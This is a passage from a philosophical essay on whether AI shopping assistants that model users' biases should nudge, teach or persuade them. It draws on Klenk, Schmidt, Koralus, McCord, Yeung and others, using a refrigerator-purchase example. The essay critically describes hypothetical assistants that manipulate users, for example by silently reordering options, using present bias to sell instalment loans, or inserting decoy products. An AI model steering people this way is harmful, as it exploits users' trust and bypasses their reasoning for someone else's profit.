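| Teach the comparison | No | No | Only if it picked the method for the answer it gives |
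| Put the efficient model first, silently | Yes, if the user takes whatever is on top | Yes | Yes, if it chose the order because it works on this user |
| Use the bias to sell the instalment plan | Partly, since the user considers the offer but undervalues the later payments | The terms needn't be, but the targeting is | Yes |

The hidden-influence definition is too lenient on the loan. A lender could print every term in large type, admit that it is targeting people who dislike upfront costs, and still profit from users whose bias keeps them from seeing what the later payments cost. The bypassing definition is a little better, depending on how much deliberation counts as "sufficient". One of Sunstein's own test cases is a credit card that advertises a very low introductory rate. On Klenk's definition, the pitch is clearly manipulative, because the assistant leads with "nothing to pay today"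 to get a signature, not to help the user judge whether the loan is a good idea.

Under Klenk's definition, even the harmless-looking acts can be manipulative. His example of a doubtful output is a health assistant that looks at someone's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". An assistant could point out a user's present bias in the same spirit. Teaching users to add ten years of electricity costs to each price tag can also be manipulative. This method ignores discounting, so it values the savings from an efficient refrigerator at $600 when they are worth about $457 today. The error doesn't matter if the efficient model costs $300 more, but if it costs $500 more, the method favors a purchase that isn't worthwhile after discounting. If an assistant taught the cruder method because it sold more efficient refrigerators, it would be manipulating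 the user even though the addition was correct.

Klenk's definition also suits assistants better because it doesn't require intention. Sunstein insists that manipulation must be intentional, and Wilkinson says that it depends on what the nudgers intend. That seems right for governments. But if training has given an assistant a habit of steering that nobody planned, both accounts would probably imply that it isn't manipulating anyone. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces intention with function. A video recommender built to select whatever keeps people watching, regardless of whether they have a reason to watch, can therefore manipulate them without anybody intending it to.

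The kindly cafeteria manager and the lender are both manipulators under this definition, so the definition can't by itself distinguish a nudge that helps the user from a loan that mostly helps the lender. Klenk accepts this because he thinks an act either is manipulation or isn't, while how wrong it is depends on the context. The definition is also hard to apply. Two assistants could write the same sentence, one manipulatively and one not, and to tell which was which, someone would have to know what their training had rewarded.

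### What defenders of nudging can answer

In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas separates two charges that critics tend to conflate. One is that a nudge subverts rationality, meaning that people reason worse than they would have without it. The other is that it harnesses irrationality, meaning that it works through an irrational process, even if people would have been just as irrational anyway. Several of the replies to critics answer only one of these charges.

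One reply is that removing a nudge doesn't restore anybody's reasoning. Schmidt and Engelen note that if the cafeteria puts the apples back where they were, customers still follow the same heuristics. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, similarly argues that people keep their full agency because they stay free to choose and always exercise agency within some choice architecture. This reply answers the charge of subversion for cafeterias, but not for the flashed message about teeth, which adds a distortion that wasn't there. It also doesn't answer the charge of harnessing: Hausman and Welch concede that unavoidable shaping must be permissible, but still object that deliberate shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another".

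Defenders also reply that a nudge can help people act on their own ends. This is the idea behind means paternalism, and Bovens's account of weakness of will supports it. If a user planned a year ago to buy the efficient refrigerator but balks in the shop, a nudge brings them closer to their own plan. This is a good reply to the complaint about ends, as long as the assistant knows what the user's ends are. But Bovens warns that even when statistics show that most people in someone's position regret a certain choice, that person may correctly say, "I won't". An assistant whose bias model rests on studies of other people will meet users like this. And even if the nudge matches the user's ends perfectly, the assistant has still bypassed the user's reasoning, which is a separate complaint.

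Andreas Schmidt tries to answer that complaint by arguing that the heuristics nudges use needn't be irrational. As Douglas explains it, Schmidt holds that a way of deciding is rational if it reliably achieves the person's ends in the type of environment they are in. On this view, sticking with the default is sensible where somebody competent has set it with care, and a good nudge makes people more rational because it fits their surroundings to the way they decide.

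Douglas replies by imagining a prison cafeteria so cool that the prisoners drink too little. The staff spray the air with a hormone that the body produces when it is short of water. The prisoners know about the spray but have nowhere else to eat. They become thirsty and drink, which is good for them. Thirst is normally a reliable guide to when to drink, and the spray makes it more reliable in that room, so by Schmidt's standard the staff have neither harnessed irrationality nor subverted rationality. Yet hardly anyone would say that the staff had treated the prisoners as rational agents. Douglas leaves open whether this should make people more relaxed about such drugs or less relaxed about nudges. Being less relaxed about nudges seems more plausible. Rationality in Schmidt's sense is worth having, but someone can make a person more rational in this sense without treating them as a reasoner.

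The word "reliably" makes Schmidt's standard give awkward results for assistants. A user who always takes the assistant's top suggestion may be deciding very well. But if the developer then signs a deal with an appliance maker and starts giving the top place to whoever pays, the same habit works against the user, even though nothing on the screen has changed. Schmidt's defence doesn't cover the instalment plan, because the lender profits from the same β that keeps this user from saving money.

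Neil Levy goes further and denies that nudges bypass reasoning. He rejects the premise, set out in an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, that people can take in genuine reasons only through slow, conscious reflection. Levy argues that nudges draw people's attention to considerations and dispose them to respond according to how good those considerations are. For instance, a default can imply a recommendation, which gives people a reason to choose it when it comes from someone knowledgeable.

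Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, is sympathetic to Levy but thinks he hasn't explained enough. A tobacco advertisement draws attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to smoke. Levy would say that the mechanism is misfiring, and Parmer objects that this needs an account of what the mechanism is and when it works properly. The refrigerator list has the same difficulty. If the assistant puts the better machine first, and the user reads first place as advice, then the user has a reason to buy it. That reason is weak, though, because the assistant also has the $300 and $60-a-year figures and hasn't told the user what they add up to. Levy shows that some nudges give reasons, but not that they give the reasons a person would most want to have.

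Parmer defends nudging by arguing that people can still guide themselves when a nudge relies on a rule that is good in the situation, involves their own view of what matters, and is one they drop when they see a reason to do otherwise. For example, many customers pick the first snack that is good enough, which Parmer treats as a reasonable rule for people with limited time. They use their own idea of "good enough", and they can drop the rule if they suspect that the shop has hidden something better. Parmer knows of no direct test of whether people do drop such rules when they see a reason to.

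This reply holds up better than the others, but Parmer describes how a grocer could exploit it. The grocer puts high-profit snacks by the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, by the tills. Customers pick the first snack that is good enough. They reason well, and the grocer relies on that. Parmer still calls this manipulation, because the grocer uses people's ability to guide themselves to serve the grocer's own ends. An assistant with a model of users' biases is in a stronger position than the grocer, because it can also predict fairly well what each user will settle for.

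Defenders can therefore show that a well-designed nudge needn't make anyone's choice less rational or less their own. But they haven't answered Hausman and Welch's complaint that one party is using another's weakness when it could have given reasons. This complaint has limited force against a cafeteria, which has few ways of giving reasons.

### The cafeteria and the adviser

Unlike Carolyn, an assistant can explain itself to each customer. Even Schmidt and Engelen, who think the nudge programme survives its critics, prefer informing and persuading people where that works. Defenders of nudging tend to point to cases where it doesn't, such as bends in the road where drivers ignore the warning sign but slow down for painted lines. An assistant in a car may sometimes face the same problem, but one that helps someone buy a refrigerator usually has time to explain.

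The harder case is the user who has read the argument and still says no. The user may disagree, perhaps because they expect to move house in three years and leave the refrigerator behind. If the assistant then quietly reorders the list, it is trying to get the result it failed to get by argument. Wilkinson similarly argues that officials who say they will try nudging first, and regulate if it fails, are plainly trying to get a particular result. If the user instead agrees with the argument but can't bring themselves to pay, the assistant can ask whether they would like help sticking to their plan. A cafeteria manager has to treat these two kinds of people alike because the manager can't tell them apart, but an assistant has little excuse for guessing when it can find out by asking one question.

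People don't want a debate about every purchase, but a recommendation with a reason is hardly longer than one without. "I'd get the second one, because it costs $300 more and saves $60 a year" takes a few seconds to read, and a user who finds the reason unconvincing can reject the recommendation.

The assistant also differs from the cafeteria in its role, which Sunstein thinks matters a great deal to how people should judge manipulation. People tolerate a good deal of manipulation from advertisers because everybody knows they want to sell. But someone who studied the psychology of influence to get their friends to do things would be treating those friends as instruments. A user who types "which of these should I get?" is addressing the assistant as they would a knowledgeable friend or a doctor. If the assistant answers as an advertiser would, it takes advantage of trust that people don't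 place in advertisers.

Trust also makes some influence more acceptable. Bovens observes that a government may set a pension default for the same reason that a doctor recommends a treatment, which is that most people know little about the matter and have a clear goal. Following such advice is sensible unless the adviser is compromised. Parmer gives the example of a health expert who says on national television that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. A viewer who suspects that a cigarette maker pays the expert's salary can stop believing him. Users need to know that they are getting a recommendation, what it is based on, and who gains if they follow it to have the same protection, and they can't learn any of this from a list that has been silently ordered for them.

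An adviser can steer someone without saying anything false, as Parmer's opening case shows. A surgeon wants a patient to agree to throat surgery and suspects that he will give too much weight to the feeding tube and the painful recovery. She considers telling him that four out of five patients are free of cancer for at least five years, rather than that one in five still suffers from it. She would also tell him everything about the tube, so he would have every fact he needs and she would break no disclosure rule. But he would think he was hearing her honest picture of the odds, when she had chosen the version she expected to get his consent. It would be better to give him both figures and say that she thinks he should have the operation.

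This would probably influence him at least as much as the favourable framing. Likewise, an assistant that says "I'd get the second one" probably influences a user at least as much as one that only moves it up the list. So an assistant respects its users by influencing them through reasons they can examine, rather than by influencing them as little as possible. The more influence an adviser has, the more it needs to do this.

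### If every sentence frames

A defender of nudging can argue that there is no real difference between steering and persuading, because any wording the assistant chooses will influence people beyond the facts it states. "This one saves you $60 a year" and "that one wastes $60 a year" state the same fact, but people tend to react more strongly to the loss. If the assistant knows this, choosing either sentence is a nudge.

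The critics are aware of this objection. Wilkinson accepts that people couldn't use most information without some framing, and that the same technique can manipulate in one case and not in another. For example, his water bill in New Zealand tells him how much an average family of each size uses. Some customers may cut down to conform, but Wilkinson, whose household was above average, looked for a leak and fixed it. Sunstein says that framing isn't the same as manipulation, and he is inclined to let officials talk about losses, since people can still weigh all the considerations. He is more critical of banks that urged customers to "STAY PROTECTED" by opting in to expensive overdrafts.

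Hausman and Welch think there is "a huge difference in aim and attitude" between offering someone facts and valid arguments and exploiting their loss aversion. They think so even though they accept that a speaker with a weak argument may still persuade people with a soft smile or an air of authority, and that purely rational persuasion may not exist.

They are right that impure persuasion is still different from exploitation, and the difference often shows in the wording. Spread over ten years, the efficient refrigerator costs $2.50 a month more to buy and $5 a month less to run. This framing makes both sums look small, but it shrinks them equally. A seller who wrote "$300 more today, for a saving of just $5 a month" would be using true figures to make the efficient model look bad. The lender's "nothing today and $55 a year" leaves out the $550 total. An assistant can't avoid framing, but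 it can put both sides of a comparison in the same units.

The wording alone won't always show whether an assistant is explaining or steering, because it may fit its words to a user for good reasons. Someone who budgets by the month will understand monthly figures best, but those figures might also make the offer hardest for them to refuse. Hausman and Welch would separate the two by the speaker's aim, and the closest thing an assistant has to an aim may be whatever its training rewarded. If the developer rewards completed purchases, the assistant will learn the phrasings that sell, and it will use honest ones only with users on whom they work. It would learn to explain if the developer instead asked users a week later what the refrigerator had cost them and what it would save, and rewarded the assistant when they knew.

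## The case for training judgement instead of steering it

An assistant could honestly explain every refrigerator a user considers and still leave the user no better at choosing a boiler. Some critics of nudging would call that a failure, because they think help should make people better at deciding for themselves. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made this complaint in his 2014 review of Sunstein's book *Why Nudge?* in The New York Review of Books, pointing out that a nudge leaves people's bad rules of thumb unchanged. Employees enrolled in a pension plan by default stay in it through the same inertia that had kept them out. A diner who always orders the first dish on the menu still does, and eats better only because someone has moved a better dish to the top.

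Waldron accepts that automatic enrolment with an easy opt-out hardly looks insulting. He worries more about "nudge-world", where well-meaning officials arrange almost every choice and salespeople arrange the rest. He calls himself "a notoriously poor chooser" and appreciates the help, but he would rather become a better chooser. An assistant that people consult about lunch, insurance and pensions could put them in something close to nudge-world, even if no government planned it.

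### What a boost does

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) contrast nudges with boosts, which build people's own skill at making choices. A nudge such as a default works on people who do nothing, but a boost needs their attention and effort. Its purpose therefore has to be clear to them, and they can refuse it.

Herzog and Hertwig (2025), in *Boosting*, give an example from medicine. At an outpatient clinic, 10 percent of walk-in patients have sepsis. Of those who have it, 80 percent show a certain set of symptoms, and so do 10 percent of those who don't. A patient walks in with the symptoms. The chance that this patient has sepsis is

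(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47 percent

but few people can see that from the percentages. It is much easier to imagine 100 patients. Ten have sepsis, and eight of them show the symptoms. Ninety don't have it, and nine of them show the symptoms anyway. So 17 patients have the symptoms, and eight of the 17 have sepsis.

If a clinic presents its figures this way, it gives doctors a short-term boost, which helps only with this problem. A long-term boost teaches them to make the conversion themselves. Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer taught it with a computer tutorial in under two hours, and people's performance hadn't dropped 15 weeks later.

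For the refrigerator, the user needs a different lesson, which is how to convert the extra price into a yearly cost. At the δ of 0.95 used earlier, a dollar a year for ten years is worth about $7.60 today, so the user can divide the extra price by 7.6. An extra $300 comes to about $39 a year, which is less than the $60 saving, so the efficient model is worth buying. It is not worth an extra $500, which comes to about $66 a year. Herzog and Hertwig note that a simpler, slightly less precise rule may work as well in practice because people remember it and use it. Dividing by ten, which is the same as adding up ten years of electricity savings without discounting, might be good enough for anyone whose choices are rarely close.

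A rule that works for one purchase can also give the wrong answer for another. For a boiler that lasts 15 years, the right divisor is about 10.2. A user who remembered only "divide by 7.6" would turn down a boiler that costs $900 more and saves $100 a year, although the savings are worth about $1,020 today. To choose well next time, the user has to understand where the divisor comes from or know to ask for a new one.

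Arithmetic doesn't remove present bias, either. A user with a β of 0.6 can do the sum correctly and still feel that the savings are worth only $274. For this problem, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest motivational boosts, which help people manage their self-control. In one experiment they cite, people who interacted with digitally aged images of themselves became more willing to wait for a larger reward. Herzog and Hertwig also recommend "self-nudging", in which people learn to rearrange their surroundings. An app called one sec makes users wait a few seconds before it opens any app they have said they want to use less. After six weeks, they were opening those apps 57 percent less. A refrigerator buyer who knows they have a present bias could place the order a month before payment is due, when both the price and the savings are still in the future.

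Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff offer a rough test for telling nudges from boosts: take the intervention away. If people go back to behaving as they did before, it was probably a nudge. If the new behaviour lasts, it was more likely a boost. For an assistant, this would mean seeing what its users buy without it. But a nudge that someone meets every day can leave a habit behind, and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say that such a nudge has turned into a boost. That seems generous, because a user who has got used to buying whatever carries a green label would pass the test without being able to say what the label means. A more telling test would give the user an unfamiliar choice with the same structure, such as whether to buy a heat pump with a high price and low running costs.

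### An assistant that is usually right

Brendan McCord's 2026 reply to Sunstein, for the Cosmos Institute, mostly argues against an answer Sunstein could give, that a good enough assistant makes the skill of judgement unnecessary. Mill wrote that mental and moral powers, like muscles, "are improved only by being used". McCord takes this to mean that choosing matters less for the quality of each decision than for its effect on the person choosing. Someone who accepts an excellent recommendation for a car gets a better car but no practice in weighing options.

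McCord reads Hayek in the same way. Much knowledge of local circumstances doesn't exist for an assistant to collect until people produce it by choosing and living with the result. Someone may learn that a humming refrigerator bothers them only after buying one.

His main argument is that deferring to the assistant reinforces itself. The more often the assistant does better than the user, the more sensible it is to defer, but deferring gives the user less practice and so widens the gap. This is hard to notice. Suppose a user left alone makes the right choice seven times in ten, and the assistant nine times in ten. Following the assistant gains two good choices in every ten. If years of deferring reduce the user's own score to five, the gain rises to four. Anyone who measures the assistant's benefit by comparing its choices with the user's would report that the benefit had doubled, although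 the advice hadn't improved. A fairer comparison would be with the choices this user would have made after years of practice, but nobody can observe those directly.

McCord adds that a dishonest assistant can exploit the habit of deferring to an honest one, because people who have stopped weighing things up for themselves will struggle to notice when the advice starts to serve somebody else. He also expects some people to be harmed more than others, since those who already deliberate well will use the assistant as a source of information while others let it decide.

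### Does judgement weaken without use?

The ratchet depends on people losing skill when they defer. Danaher's *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* describes an older version of this dispute. In 1911 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that civilisation advances as people become able to do more things without thinking about them. He compared thinking to a cavalry charge, which an army should save for decisive moments. On this view, an assistant that handles trivial choices leaves its user fresher for important ones. The writer Nicholas Carr replied in 2014 that people who hand over mental work may lose the ability to think the important thoughts. He relied partly on the "generation effect", a 1970s finding that people remember material better when they work harder to memorise it.

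McCord cites more recent evidence from a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues. High-school students who practised with ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on the practice work but 17 percent lower on an exam they took without it. A tutor built on the same model, which gave hints and withheld the answers, removed most of the loss. How the assistant responded to questions therefore seems to have mattered more than whether students had an assistant.

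This is good evidence that people don't learn a skill by letting something else exercise it. It is weaker evidence for McCord's claim about judgement, because the students learned less of a new skill rather than losing one they had already mastered. The result therefore applies more to a generation that grows up with assistants, which is McCord's greatest fear, than to older adults who have already made many such choices themselves. School mathematics also has right answers that a teacher can mark, whereas much of the skill in choosing is knowing what one cares about.

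McCord also cites evidence on whether people would notice a loss. In a 2025 study, experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI coding tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The slowdown wasn't a loss of skill, and the finding is probably out of date because the tools have improved so much since. But the programmers' mistaken belief is a reason not to rely on users' reports that their judgement is as good as ever.

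Some evidence comes from choices outside school. People usually demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, and Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, cites research in which this bias shrank as people gained experience of trading. Practice can evidently improve choices as well as exam results. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hazards of Putting Ethics on Autopilot* warns that constant nudging by software may make employees less willing and less able to reflect on the ethics of their work. To test McCord's ratchet directly, researchers could give some people an assistant for a year's purchases, take it away, and compare their next choices with those of people who never had it.

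It also isn't obvious that people should be judged without their tools. In *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism*, published on In Due Course, the philosopher Joseph Heath dismisses Waldron's position as "Enlightenment 1.0". Danaher's discussion of tools suggests one reason to sympathize with Heath. Someone with pen and paper is a much better mathematician than the same person without them, and hardly anyone regrets the sums they can no longer do in their head. Similarly, a user loses little by letting an assistant work out that the savings are worth $457 today. But the calculation doesn't settle whether this month's cash matters more to the user than the savings. A user who lets the assistant decide that as well gives up the practice that Mill valued, and the assistant's developer, unlike a pen's maker, may profit from the decision.

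### Assistants that ask and argue

Koralus wants an assistant to behave like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor's views influence which questions come up, but the tutor wants the student to reach a position that holds up when the student considers the questions that matter. Koralus calls this state "erotetic equilibrium" ("erotetic" means "relating to questions"). People don't have to ask themselves every question before acting. For example, someone who has stocked the fridge with care can eat whatever is in it, because the choice would hold up if they thought about it.

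A nudge can lead people away from a choice they would endorse on reflection. Koralus imagines a hurried customer on a food delivery app who would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would still want them after thinking about it. A banner shows today's most popular order, and the customer worries about missing out and orders that instead. The banner is accurate, but the customer wouldn't endorse that reason for ordering.

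Koralus also argues that nudges make people worse at adapting, even when the nudges are correct. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a final-salary pension, so accepting what the employer offered was a sensible strategy. It stopped working when pensions changed. Automatic enrolment fixes the outcome but leaves people just as unused to planning when conditions change again. Personalising the nudge doesn't help, because it still depends on somebody's model of how the world works, and the user rarely gets to consider the options that the model rules out.

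With the refrigerator, a tutor-like assistant might ask how long the user expects to keep it, whether the $300 would come out of this month's spending or out of savings, and what the user would have said about the purchase a year ago. The first two answers could change the assistant's recommendation as well as the user's mind. Questions can also steer. An assistant that asked only about electricity bills would be pushing the user towards the efficient model. Koralus accepts that a sophist can look like a philosopher, and requires the assistant itself to be seeking the truth. A practical sign of this would be that it regularly asks questions whose answers might count against the option it favours.

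Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, proposes an adviser that can argue with the user but can't overrule them. It keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to become, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian who asks whether to eat the meat that a generous host is offering. When the adviser mentions their earlier resolution, the user says it no longer matters to them. The user may have changed or may be making an excuse, so Lang thinks the adviser should neither give in at once nor hold them to the old resolution. The two should "co-reason" by giving each other reasons, and a sudden change of values needs more explanation than a small one.

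This puts more pressure on the user than Koralus's tutor would, and Lang recognises the danger. Users who think the adviser knows them better than they know themselves may accept a false description of themselves and then come to fit it. Someone who often hears that they are impulsive may stop trying to plan. Lang thinks advisers should influence people cautiously by default. Lang expects the risk to be greatest for isolated or impressionable users who consult the adviser constantly, and these users are also the most likely to lose an argument with it.

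### When teaching is the wrong help

Questions and lessons take time, and Koralus concedes that a person who had to think about every choice would be paralysed. In an emergency there may be no time. An assistant should tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, and teach the symptoms of a heart attack later.

High stakes don't guarantee that a lesson will work, either. Thaler and Sunstein observed that employees often leave retirement seminars excited about saving but then fail to follow through. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff don't claim that a boost would raise savings more than Save More Tomorrow does. Herzog and Hertwig add that few studies have followed the effects of boosts over long periods or tested them outside the laboratory. Boosts may also have much the same weakness as calorie labels. Herzog and Hertwig concede that boosts require ability and motivation, so they may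 do most for people who are already well educated.

An assistant can reduce some of these burdens. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff think people are probably most eager to learn a skill when they need it, and seminars rarely happen at that moment. An assistant is available when the user is comparing two price tags, and can explain the yearly cost in a minute. But someone who makes a decision only once in a lifetime may never use the skill again, so a clear recommendation with reasons is probably better.

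In *The ethics of boost*, Bovens (2025) raises the harder problem that better understanding can lead to more deaths. He describes an infographic that compares 200 women who go for breast cancer screening with 200 who don't. Four of the unscreened women die of breast cancer, compared with three of the screened women. But three of the screened women also go through treatment for a cancer that would never have threatened their lives. Britain's National Health Service gives these figures in words in its leaflet but declined to publish the infographic, which also makes clear that 11 of the 12 screened women who survive after treatment would have survived without screening. Bovens suspects the service feared that the infographic would deter women from screening. Screening saves about 1,300 lives a year, and he suggests that officials might reasonably "boost a bit less" to avoid reducing that number.

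This argument may work for a health service, which answers for the whole population, but it is much less convincing for an assistant that is advising one woman and has no population-wide total to protect. She has a 1 in 200 chance of avoiding death from breast cancer and a 3 in 200 chance of needless treatment, and she will bear the outcome herself. Obscure figures can also do harm. In 1995 a British committee announced that a new contraceptive pill doubled the risk of thrombosis, without saying that the increase was from about 1 woman in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Herzog and Hertwig cite an estimate that the scare led to 13,000 additional abortions the following year.

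People may also reasonably decide not to choose. In a reply to *Moving from nudging to boosting* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025), Bovens says that he can improve his diet either by nudging himself or by giving his spouse permission to plan healthy meals and nudge him. He is still acting autonomously, because he gave the permission. Danaher similarly lets an accountant do his tax returns. He accepts that some tasks seem to demand a person's own involvement, and cites the philosopher Michael Sandel's example of a best man who pays someone else to write his speech. For most people, choosing a refrigerator is much more like doing a tax return than writing a best man's speech.

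An assistant that required a lesson before ordering anything would also be paternalistic, because it would be improving users' characters against their wishes. Boosters can't consistently want this, because they hold that people are free to refuse a boost. McCord could reply that people who hand over every choice may eventually be unable to take any back. That is a reason to keep enough judgement to supervise an adviser, which is much less than they would need to replace one. For example, a client can notice that an accountant's fees have doubled without knowing tax law.

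### What a bias model is good for

A bias model is useful for teaching as well as nudging, because a teacher needs to know what a pupil gets wrong. Two users may turn down the same refrigerator, one because they have never compared running costs and the other because any large payment today feels unbearable. The first needs a rule for comparing yearly costs, and the second needs help committing in advance. An assistant that couldn't tell them apart would give one of them the wrong lesson.

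An assistant's mistakes do less harm when it teaches than when it steers. If it silently reorders the list because it has misjudged a user's present bias (β), the user may never find out. A user who is offered a lesson on present bias when they are only short of cash this month loses a minute and can correct the assistant.

Boosting may also require a less detailed model of the user than nudging does. Herzog and Hertwig describe an experiment in which people took an eight-question test of extraversion. Afterwards they were better at recognising advertisements aimed at their own personality type, whether or not anyone had told them their result, so thinking about themselves was apparently enough. An assistant might similarly help a user see through "nothing to pay today" by asking a few questions about how they handle large payments, without storing an estimate of their β.

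If the assistant keeps a model of the user's biases, tracking the model's accuracy over time can help show how the assistant is using it. A nudge leaves the bias in place, so last year's model should still predict the user's choices. Successful teaching should gradually make the old model less accurate, at least for the choices it covered. A developer that earns money from users' dependence has little reason to want that. Until the model goes out of date, it can also be used to predict which offers the user will find hardest to refuse.

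## The case against unaccountable power to steer

The company that runs an assistant holds models of all its users' biases. Suppose it only ever uses them to help people compare running costs and keep to their own plans. Some philosophers would still say the company's power over its users is wrong in itself, however good each nudge may be, because the company could start using the same models to sell loans tomorrow and its users would have no way to stop it.

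### Power that nobody has used yet

The objection comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy. Its best-known living defender, Philip Pettit, holds that people are unfree when they are subject to domination, meaning that someone else has the power to impose their will on them, even if that person never uses it. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, calls this relationship "alien control" and asks whether nudging creates it.

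In an example borrowed from Pettit, someone who wants to eat less sugar gives their partner the key to the candy cabinet and can have it back at 24 hours' notice. The partner interferes with what the person eats but doesn't dominate them, because the person set the terms and can end the arrangement. By the same reasoning, a stranger who took the key without asking would dominate the person even while leaving the cabinet open.

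Schmidt argues that nudging can leave people's options open and serve their own ends even when nobody controls the nudger, so these usual defences of nudging don't address the objection about domination.

But he defines alien control broadly, as the ability to influence someone's life in a way that person doesn't control. A newspaper columnist has that ability, but it would be odd to say she dominates her readers. Schmidt considers the worry that the power to nudge is too slight to count, and replies that systematic nudging adds up once it reaches many areas of people's lives. That reply works better for assistants than for columnists. A column's readers can see all of it and know that everyone else is reading the same text, whereas an assistant may advise a person privately on food, money and health in a single afternoon.

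### Schmidt's test

Schmidt raises the objection to defend governments against it. He thinks a government can nudge its citizens without dominating them if the nudging is transparent and democratically controlled.

For Schmidt, transparency requires that a "watchful person", a phrase he takes from Bovens, could spot each nudge with reasonable effort and work out what it is for, even if not everybody notices it. People also need to know which kinds of nudges the government uses and why, both before and after it introduces them. Schmidt points out that other policies are often much harder to follow. A European shopper would struggle to work out how subsidies and tariffs had affected the vegetables on sale, but could easily understand why a cafeteria had moved the salad.

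Democratic control means that people have an equal share of influence over the nudging, and that their influence pushes it in a direction they favour. They needn't all take part. Someone riding a horse that is already going the right way can leave the reins alone and still be in control, because they would pull them if the horse turned. Courts, regulators and campaign groups can exercise control on citizens' behalf. Schmidt distinguishes control from consent, since people can agree to an arrangement and then lose all say in how it continues.

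### Would a company pass?

ChatGPT is a useful case because it has carried advertisements since February 2026 and OpenAI has published a good deal about them.

OpenAI does fairly well at telling people which kinds of influence it uses. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats, and promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you."

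A watchful person can spot each ad in ChatGPT, because OpenAI labels ads and sets them apart from the answer. Steering within the answer is harder to spot. In Carolyn's cafeteria, a watchful customer can see that the salad comes first for everyone. A ChatGPT user who asks about refrigerators sees one list, written for them, and doesn't know what anyone else got. If they ask again and the order changes, that may be chance. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has broken its promise, but a user can't check this from inside a conversation.

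Users do have some control over ads. OpenAI lets them dismiss an ad, delete their ad data and manage personalisation at any time. In the EU, according to Cornelißen's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026), past chats can shape ads only if the user consents, though generic ads may still draw on the current conversation.

But OpenAI writes the rules that these settings work within. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) counts four changes to its ad rules between March and August. When the ads first appeared, *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) noted that the company had reserved the right to add new "formats, objectives and buying models". Users have no vote in these decisions and nobody to represent them. Their influence is also unequal, because those who can afford a Plus subscription can avoid ads altogether, while those on the free tier have to accept fewer messages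 to do so.

A company like this therefore meets Schmidt's transparency condition for its labelled ads but almost completely fails his condition of democratic control. Schmidt thinks private nudging in general fails both conditions, and he concludes that people who worry about domination should want more public intervention, which he calls "containment". A government can ban a private nudge, tell companies which defaults to use, or nudge back, as Britain did with traffic-light labels on food, though sometimes the threat of regulation is enough. Citizens would then control the company indirectly, through the state.

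### Steering that follows the user

Schmidt mostly had fixed arrangements in mind, such as a default or the order of dishes. Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, describes steering that changes as people respond to it. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Both leave drivers free to do as they like, but the hump slows an ambulance as much as any other vehicle, whereas Google Maps gives each driver their own route. If a driver ignores an instruction, Google Maps immediately gives a new one based on their location and current traffic.

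Yeung says that a hypernudge adjusts people's choices through data that flows in three directions. In the refrigerator case, it would go like this:

1. The assistant responds to this user. They skip the efficient model, so it describes the extra $300 as $2.50 a month over ten years.
2. The result goes back to the company, which can reuse it. It now has a record that monthly figures work on this user, and it can apply that to insurance or a car.
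3. The company learns from everybody. If monthly figures work on most people who balk at large bills, the assistant will try them first on the next such person.

Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, thinks personalisation alone doesn't make hypernudges new. One American scheme needed only a short computer script to send students different text messages about a college-aid form, depending on how much of it they had filled in. He defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback", and each nudge in such a system may be weak.

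This causes trouble for the usual defence that nudges are easy to avoid. A speed hump doesn't chase the driver down the road. Nor, Mills adds, does an official run after people who decline to be organ donors, yelling "how about just your kidneys?" A hypernudge does keep following people, until they give in or stop using the service. Suppose an assistant makes ten attempts to change a user's mind, and each has a 5 percent chance of working. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. (That is probably too high, since someone who has resisted nine attempts is likely to resist the tenth.)

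Mills describes two other burdens. The first is understanding the system. Even if a company let users adjust five of the hundred variables that rank their results, the company would still have chosen which five. The second is being experimented on, because a system that learns from feedback has to try things on people. Yeung notes that Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether emotions would spread between them.

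Still, hardly anybody feels dominated by Google Maps, Yeung's own example, even though it tracks drivers constantly. This is probably because drivers enter the destination themselves. An assistant that keeps reminding a user of a savings plan they made in January is doing much the same thing. Persistence is more worrying when somebody else has chosen the goal.

### When the nudger has something to sell

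In *Market nudges and autonomy*, Ivanković and Engelen (2022) think critics have worried too long about governments. In a working democracy, officials who nudge are supposed to keep their nudges mild, serve people's interests as people themselves see them, and justify what they do in public. They don't always do so, and Ivanković and Engelen accept that politicians may nudge to get re-elected, but voters and journalists can hold them to those principles. A company has reason to follow them only when doing so is profitable, and because it can't tax or ban anything, it has more reason than a government to make its nudges strong.

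The psychologist Dan Ariely tested how students chose between subscriptions to The Economist. When they could choose between web access for $59 and web plus print for $125, 32 out of 100 took the more expensive option. Ariely then added print alone, also for $125. Almost nobody wanted it, but it made the combined subscription look like a bargain, and 84 out of 100 took that. An assistant that chooses which three refrigerators to mention could add a similar decoy for each user.

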